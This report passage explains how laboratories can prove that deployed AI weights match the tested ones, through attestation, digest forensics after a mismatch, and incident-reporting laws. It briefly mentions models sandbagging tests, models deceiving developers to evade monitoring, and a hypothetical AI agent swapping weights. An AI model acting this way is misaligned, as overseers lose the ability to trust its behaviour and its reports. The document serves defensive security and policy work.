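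Proof of what a server loaded is useful only if someone checks it. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a signed manifest that keeps weights encrypted, makes the check automatic. It was released as a developer preview in September 2026. According to Help Net Security, the server asks a separate program, the key broker, for a single-use challenge, then returns hardware reports that tie the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a temporary key for that launch. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates haven't been revoked, and the reports are fresh. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that server can open.

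OPAQUE designed the system for developers who let customers run valuable models on the customers' own machines. A laboratory could also use it internally by encrypting the approved checkpoint and giving the key only to servers that run approved software. That would protect the checkpoint from theft, but it wouldn't stop someone from serving a different, unencrypted model. To prevent that, the approved software would have to reject any weights whose digest didn't match the approved one, and customers would need the servers' reports to confirm that this software was running.

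All 91 public tests pass, but they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key, so it involves no isolated hardware. The tests can show that the broker's rules work as written, for example that it withholds the key when there is a mismatch, but not that a particular machine produces genuine reports.

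OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Anyone relying on the system would need to repeat that test on their own machines.

### Attacks on the hardware and trust in its makers

Researchers have broken trusted execution environments several times. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that extracted secrets by watching patterns in encrypted memory, disrupted isolated environments with malicious interrupts, or made two memory addresses refer to the same place. Because the measurement includes the firmware, a verifier can reject reports from firmware versions with known flaws. This check doesn't help if a signing key is stolen, because the thief can forge a report that lists safe firmware.

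Most of these designs do not address this problem. Atlas excludes physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use or memory patterns), and Duddu and He exclude side channels.

Attestation is a strong check against an engineer who swaps a checkpoint from a laptop, because that person has no physical access to the servers and would find breaking the hardware far harder than editing a file. It is much weaker against a laboratory that wants to deceive an auditor or a government, because the laboratory may own the machines and the building they are in. Running the model on an outside company's cloud would help, since the laboratory would then need that company's cooperation to tamper with the hardware.

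The verifier also has to trust the chip maker. Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon could sign a false report, or a government could compel one of them to. Duddu and He's system depends on both Intel and NVIDIA, because it uses Intel's certificates for the processor and an NVIDIA service to check the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which report to trust. This makes a leak more likely, because the weights and test questions enter every system, and a flaw in any one of them could expose both.

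### The model's identity and its behavior

Matching digests show only that the server runs the weights that someone tested. If an insider planted a backdoor before the audit, the digests would still match.

Attested audits make it harder to cheat on the test, because the developer can't train on questions it has never seen or show the auditor a different model. However, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat the quality of the tests as a separate problem from their security, and a harder one. They note that a model might deliberately underperform, and that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that testers drew out everything a model can do.

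### Cost at frontier scale

Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which isolation slowed models by less than 7%. At that rate, isolation would add less than a dollar to the 10-million-token test that cost $12 on a GPU. It would add more to the cost of serving customers because the slowdown applies to every request. A company that spends $1 billion a year on servers could need up to $70 million more.

Those figures may not hold for the largest models. Duddu and He limited their tests to models with 7 to 9 billion weights so that everything would fit on one GPU with 94 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each and need at least 15 such GPUs. The isolation would have to cover all the GPUs and the connections between them, and the reports would have to show that each GPU holds the right part of the model.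 Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology did not support using several GPUs together. Duddu and He say that operators can now connect several, but they didn't test this.

### How close this is to use

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered how countries could prove to each other that the same model went through training, evaluation and deployment. They rated the feasibility "Medium" and estimated that it would take one to four years. They thought the technology was very close to ready and knew of no obstacle in principle, but they were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure against a well-resourced state or whether new ones would be needed.

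Since then, the components have become ordinary products. Duddu and He describe GPU-backed environments as readily available from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues compare their own published software with Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which already processes AI requests from Apple devices on servers whose software outsiders can inspect. Apple built that system to protect users' data, not to tie a model to its safety tests.

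Only prototypes and previews of a complete link from test to server exist so far. Sharif, whose company works on AI security, wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed its answers to tie them to a specific model version and its training data. The estimate of one to four years therefore still looks reasonable for models that fit on one GPU. Nothing published so far settles Scher and Thiergart's doubt about the chips for a frontier model whose own developer might attack the hardware.

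Some suggested methods don't need special hardware. Inspectors can watch a laboratory run its tests, but they must trust what the staff show them. Evaluators can also repeat their tests through the public service and check whether the model performs much as it did before, although this could miss a backdoor.

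## Responding to a mismatch, and what laws and standards require

If an engineer hashes the files about to ship and one file's hash differs from the approved hash, the cause is probably mundane, but the engineer can't know that yet. Rerunning the script and overwriting the mismatched file, which is the natural reaction, destroys the evidence that would distinguish an accident from an attack.

### The order of work

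The laboratory first pauses the release. If servers are already using the mismatched files to answer requests, it moves customers back to the previous version, which has its own digest and test results. One affected server should stay on, cut off from customers, until someone has copied its memory, because the altered weights may exist nowhere else.

Next, someone outside the release team copies the mismatched files, the manifest, the scripts and the access logs to storage that the release team can't change. The SolarWinds intruders put the original source file back after each build, so the folder's contents an hour later are weak evidence of what was built. SolarWinds now builds in environments that destroy themselves, which also destroys evidence unless each machine sends its logs elsewhere as it works. Banerjee and Aarne list tamper-proof logging among the protections that AI infrastructure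 needs. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which contains the safety rules of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, warns that information about an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer notices anything wrong.

The team should look for an innocent cause only after that. A plausible explanation, such as an updated converter, isn't enough, because it fits a tampered file as well as a legitimate one. The team should repeat the supposed change on the approved checkpoint and check whether the result matches the unexpected file bit for bit.

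| Innocent cause | What differs | What should reproduce the unexpected file |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding on different hardware | A small share of the weights, each by one rounding step | The same merge on the kind of machine that built the release |
| Reordered shards, the separate files that hold a large model | The files' digests, but no weight matrix | The approved weights, divided up in the new order |
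| Changed metadata, such as a date | The file's header | The approved file with the new header |
| A different tool version | Often many weights, by small amounts | The approved checkpoint and the new version |

Hashing each weight matrix separately quickly shows whether only the sharding or the metadata changed. The reviewer should still read the metadata, because in a GGUF file it includes the chat template. If a new tool version caused the mismatch, the team also has to find out who changed the version and compare the tool with a copy from another source.

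If the laboratory cannot reproduce the mismatched file through any innocent cause, it should treat the mismatch as a possible intrusion. It should find the first step where the files differ, return to the last verified checkpoint, rebuild the release on clean machines with new credentials, and repeat the tests.

### Finding the step from stored digests

In a toy pipeline, each weight file contains one digit. The approved checkpoint is 3 and the approved adapter adds 2, so the merged model is 5. Quantization rounds down to a multiple of 4, so the published file should contain 4, but it contains 8.

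Each step recorded the digests of its input and output files. A reviewer then repeated all the steps on another machine, starting from the approved checkpoint. The digests are again shortened SHA-256 values.

| Step | File it read | File it wrote | File the reviewer got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None | 4e074085 | 4e074085 |
| Merge | 4e074085 | ef2d127d | ef2d127d |
| Quantization | 19581e27 | 2c624232 | 4b227777 |
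| Upload | 2c624232 | 2c624232 | 4b227777 |

The quantization tool worked correctly, although its output is the first to differ from the reviewer's. The file it read has the digest 19581e27, and the merge never wrote that file. That is the digest of 9, which correctly rounds down to 8. Someone replaced the merged file between the merge and quantization, so the investigators can concentrate on the accounts that could write to that folder at the time. A log of outputs alone would have made the quantization tool look faulty.

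A compromised quantization machine could have reported a false input digest to make the fault appear to come from an earlier step. The investigators should therefore look for the file with that digest, 19581e27, and suspect the machine again if they can't find it.

The laboratory can rebuild from the merged model, ef2d127d, which is the last verified file. Restarting from the approved checkpoint, 4e074085, is also reasonable, since repeating a merge takes little compute. Any tests run on the compressed file were tests of the altered model. The laboratory should keep those results, which may help show why the model was changed, and run every automated safety test on the rebuilt file. A full new evaluation would take much longer. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the risks it covers.

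### Why old snapshots and loss records matter

In the toy example the approved checkpoint was sound. If the investigation shows that someone altered the model before approval, the laboratory needs an older copy to return to.

The 60-day training run in the section on build pipelines cost $28.8 million, or $480,000 a day. A laboratory that saves daily snapshots and finds a problem on the last day can go back one day and repeat $480,000 of training instead of starting over. To resume training, it needs a snapshot of both the weights and the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which can take up about 840 gigabytes for a 70-billion-weight model. Sixty snapshots would take up about 50 terabytes, and storing them would cost little compared with the training.

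Loss records can help check a snapshot that has no trustworthy digest. If the laboratory recorded which text it used to measure the loss when it saved the snapshot, someone can run the stored copy on that text and compare the result with the logged value. With the same text, software and hardware, an unaltered snapshot should reproduce its old loss almost exactly, so a log with five decimal places could reveal even the 0.0022 rise from Microsoft's refined edit.

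Snapshots are useful only if the laboratory keeps them long enough. SolarWinds learned of the attack on its systems about 23 months after the intruders got in. A laboratory that deletes snapshots after three months might have no clean copy left if an intrusion went undetected that long.

### When the developer must report it

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online collection of AI laws, defines four kinds:

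- unauthorized "access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

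Under that clause, a laboratory therefore has to report modified weights only if someone is killed or injured. It doesn't have to report a swap it catches before launch, or the discovery that it has spent a year serving a model that secretly favors one company's products. Catastrophic risk doesn't cover these cases either, because it means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct, such as help with a biological weapon. According to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition of death or injury.

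The clause on deceptive models does not require an injury. If an AI agent in the release pipeline deceived its developer and swapped the weights, the developer might have to report the swap, although it would not have to report the same act by a human employee.

Under California's frontier AI law, a developer must report a covered incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, so it would not apply to a model as small as the 8-billion-parameter one that Microsoft edited. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

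As amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same four definitions but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

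The version that New York first signed was broader. Under it, theft of weights or unauthorized access to them counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt, according to the National Law Review's summary. The narrower text became law on March 27, 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* dates the start of enforcement to January 2027.

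The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The code requires an initial report within five days if the model's involvement led, or probably led, to "a serious cybersecurity breach", including exfiltration of weights. This requirement doesn't mention alteration, but the code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorized actor. An intruder changing the stored weights might therefore count as exfiltration, even if they took no copy, but an engineer misusing access granted by the company probably would not.

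A swap that the laboratory catches before release looks like what the code calls a near miss, a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. A near miss alone doesn't require an incident report. But developers must update the safety report they gave the EU's AI Office if something has materially undermined their reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable, and the code lists near misses as an example. Finding that the tests covered different weights from the ones in service would surely qualify. Developers must then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

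A developer can't avoid these duties by calling the altered version a new model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which any further development by the provider is part of the same model's lifecycle.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes a broader definition of an incident. It would include "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone was harmed. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred.

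| Rule | Altered weights caught before release | Altered weights in service, nobody hurt | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | No report | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No report | No report | 72 hours |
| EU code | Perhaps, if an intruder reached the stored weights | Perhaps, on the same condition | 5 days for a security breach |
| Anthropic's proposal | Report, if malicious | Report, if malicious | 15 days |

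The table leaves out the clauses on deceptive models and catastrophic harm. If an alteration injured or killed someone, both state laws would require a report, and the EU code would require one within 10 days for a death or 15 days for serious harm to health.

Anthropic's definition fits the problem much better than current law, but it depends on intent, which is usually the last thing an investigation establishes. A digest can show that the file changed, but not why. The word "unauthorized" also makes it unclear whether the definition covers a change ordered by an executive with the authority to do so. A simpler rule would require developers to report any change to a released model's weights that they still can't explain after a fixed period, perhaps 15 days. Ordinary mistakes would rarely reach the regulator, because a laboratory with good records can reproduce them in an afternoon.

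Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a center where AI developers and national security agencies share information about threats. Sharing wouldn't depend on a legal definition. A laboratory could, for example, warn others about a tampered converter even if its own release never shipped.

### Security standards and developers' own commitments

The state laws do address preventing alteration. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It is unclear whether "unreleased" includes a closed model's weights once the company starts serving customers. The EU code's security measures continue for closed models but end when the weights become available for download, although someone with a stolen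 password could still replace the public copy.

Much of the code's detail concerns theft. Its measures include a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, encryption in storage and in transit, and trusted execution environments where appropriate. After a mismatch, investigators could also use the registry to check every copy. The code lists background checks for staff who can read or write the weights as a safeguard against insiders. But its only listed measure against sabotage of "model training and use" is to check the training data for signs of tampering, which would not reveal a checkpoint swapped after training. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act likewise lists leaks, unauthorized releases and theft among the dangers that security should address, but not alteration.

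RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls to protect weights from organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls are adapted from a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects a laboratory to be able to introduce the controls within 6 to 12 months.

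RAND's summary describes the aim as protecting weights, without separating theft from alteration. METR's example framework describes the SL3 goal as preventing theft by most malicious attackers. Banerjee and Aarne classify an earlier RAND report on securing weights as work on confidentiality. Some of the same controls should help against both theft and alteration. For example, a separate RAND list of safeguards recommends storing weights on secure servers to reduce "the risk of theft and tampering".

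Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights but don't prevent tampering. A thief has to move 140 gigabytes out of the building to steal a 70-billion-weight model, so a cap on outgoing traffic could delay the theft by days or weeks. Microsoft's seven-neuron edit changed about 84,000 weights, or 168 kilobytes at 16 bits each, and none of that data has to leave the building. A laboratory that adopts SL3 should therefore mark which of the SL3 controls would stop or record someone writing to the weights, as well as someone copying them.

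Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* addresses the wider problem in its security goal of "Preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models." By January 1, 2027, the company aims to have centralized records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them for suspicious behavior by insiders, including AI systems. If those records cover merging and quantization, an investigator would need them after a mismatch. Another project concerns "provable inference", which presumably means proving what a server computed.

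These are goals, and Anthropic can change them. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of its long-term security research, which includes provable inference, from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It also wrote that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The public version leaves out some details for security reasons, but all full-time employees can read the whole document.

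OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have accepted the code's measures against insiders and sabotage by signing its safety chapter, according to METR's *Frontier AI Regulations*. OpenAI's encryption of Astra's checkpoints and Google's SLSA proposal are more specific steps.

### What an outsider could check

Both state laws require a company to publish its framework and explain material changes within 30 days, and anyone can check whether it has done so. Each new or substantially modified model must also come with a public transparency report. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, a summary of the risk assessments, but it doesn't have to identify the weights that the company assessed.

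It is much harder to see whether a company follows its framework. Both states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, but developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Both also forbid large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance, but proving a statement false would usually require internal records or an employee willing to talk. California's law includes a route for employee reports, but the final RAISE Act omits whistleblower protections and independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

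Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests in both states. The public will see only anonymized annual summaries, due from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A summary with no weight incidents would not rule out swaps that hurt nobody. Members of the public can also file incident reports, so a customer who finds an altered model can submit the evidence.

Under New York's act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue. Morrison Foerster puts California's cap at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's proposal would scale penalties with global revenue and require an independent evaluator with access to the company's unredacted risk report and most capable models. It would not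 require the evaluator to confirm that those models are the ones customers get.

The AI Office is better placed than private outsiders to check that the tested model is the one released. It receives the developer's safety report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions, and can ask for detailed records of how the company tested the model. The code requires a description of each model version on the market, but not its digest. The AI Office could ask for the digests of the tested and deployed files, and California and New York could require developers to include them in the transparency reports they already publish.
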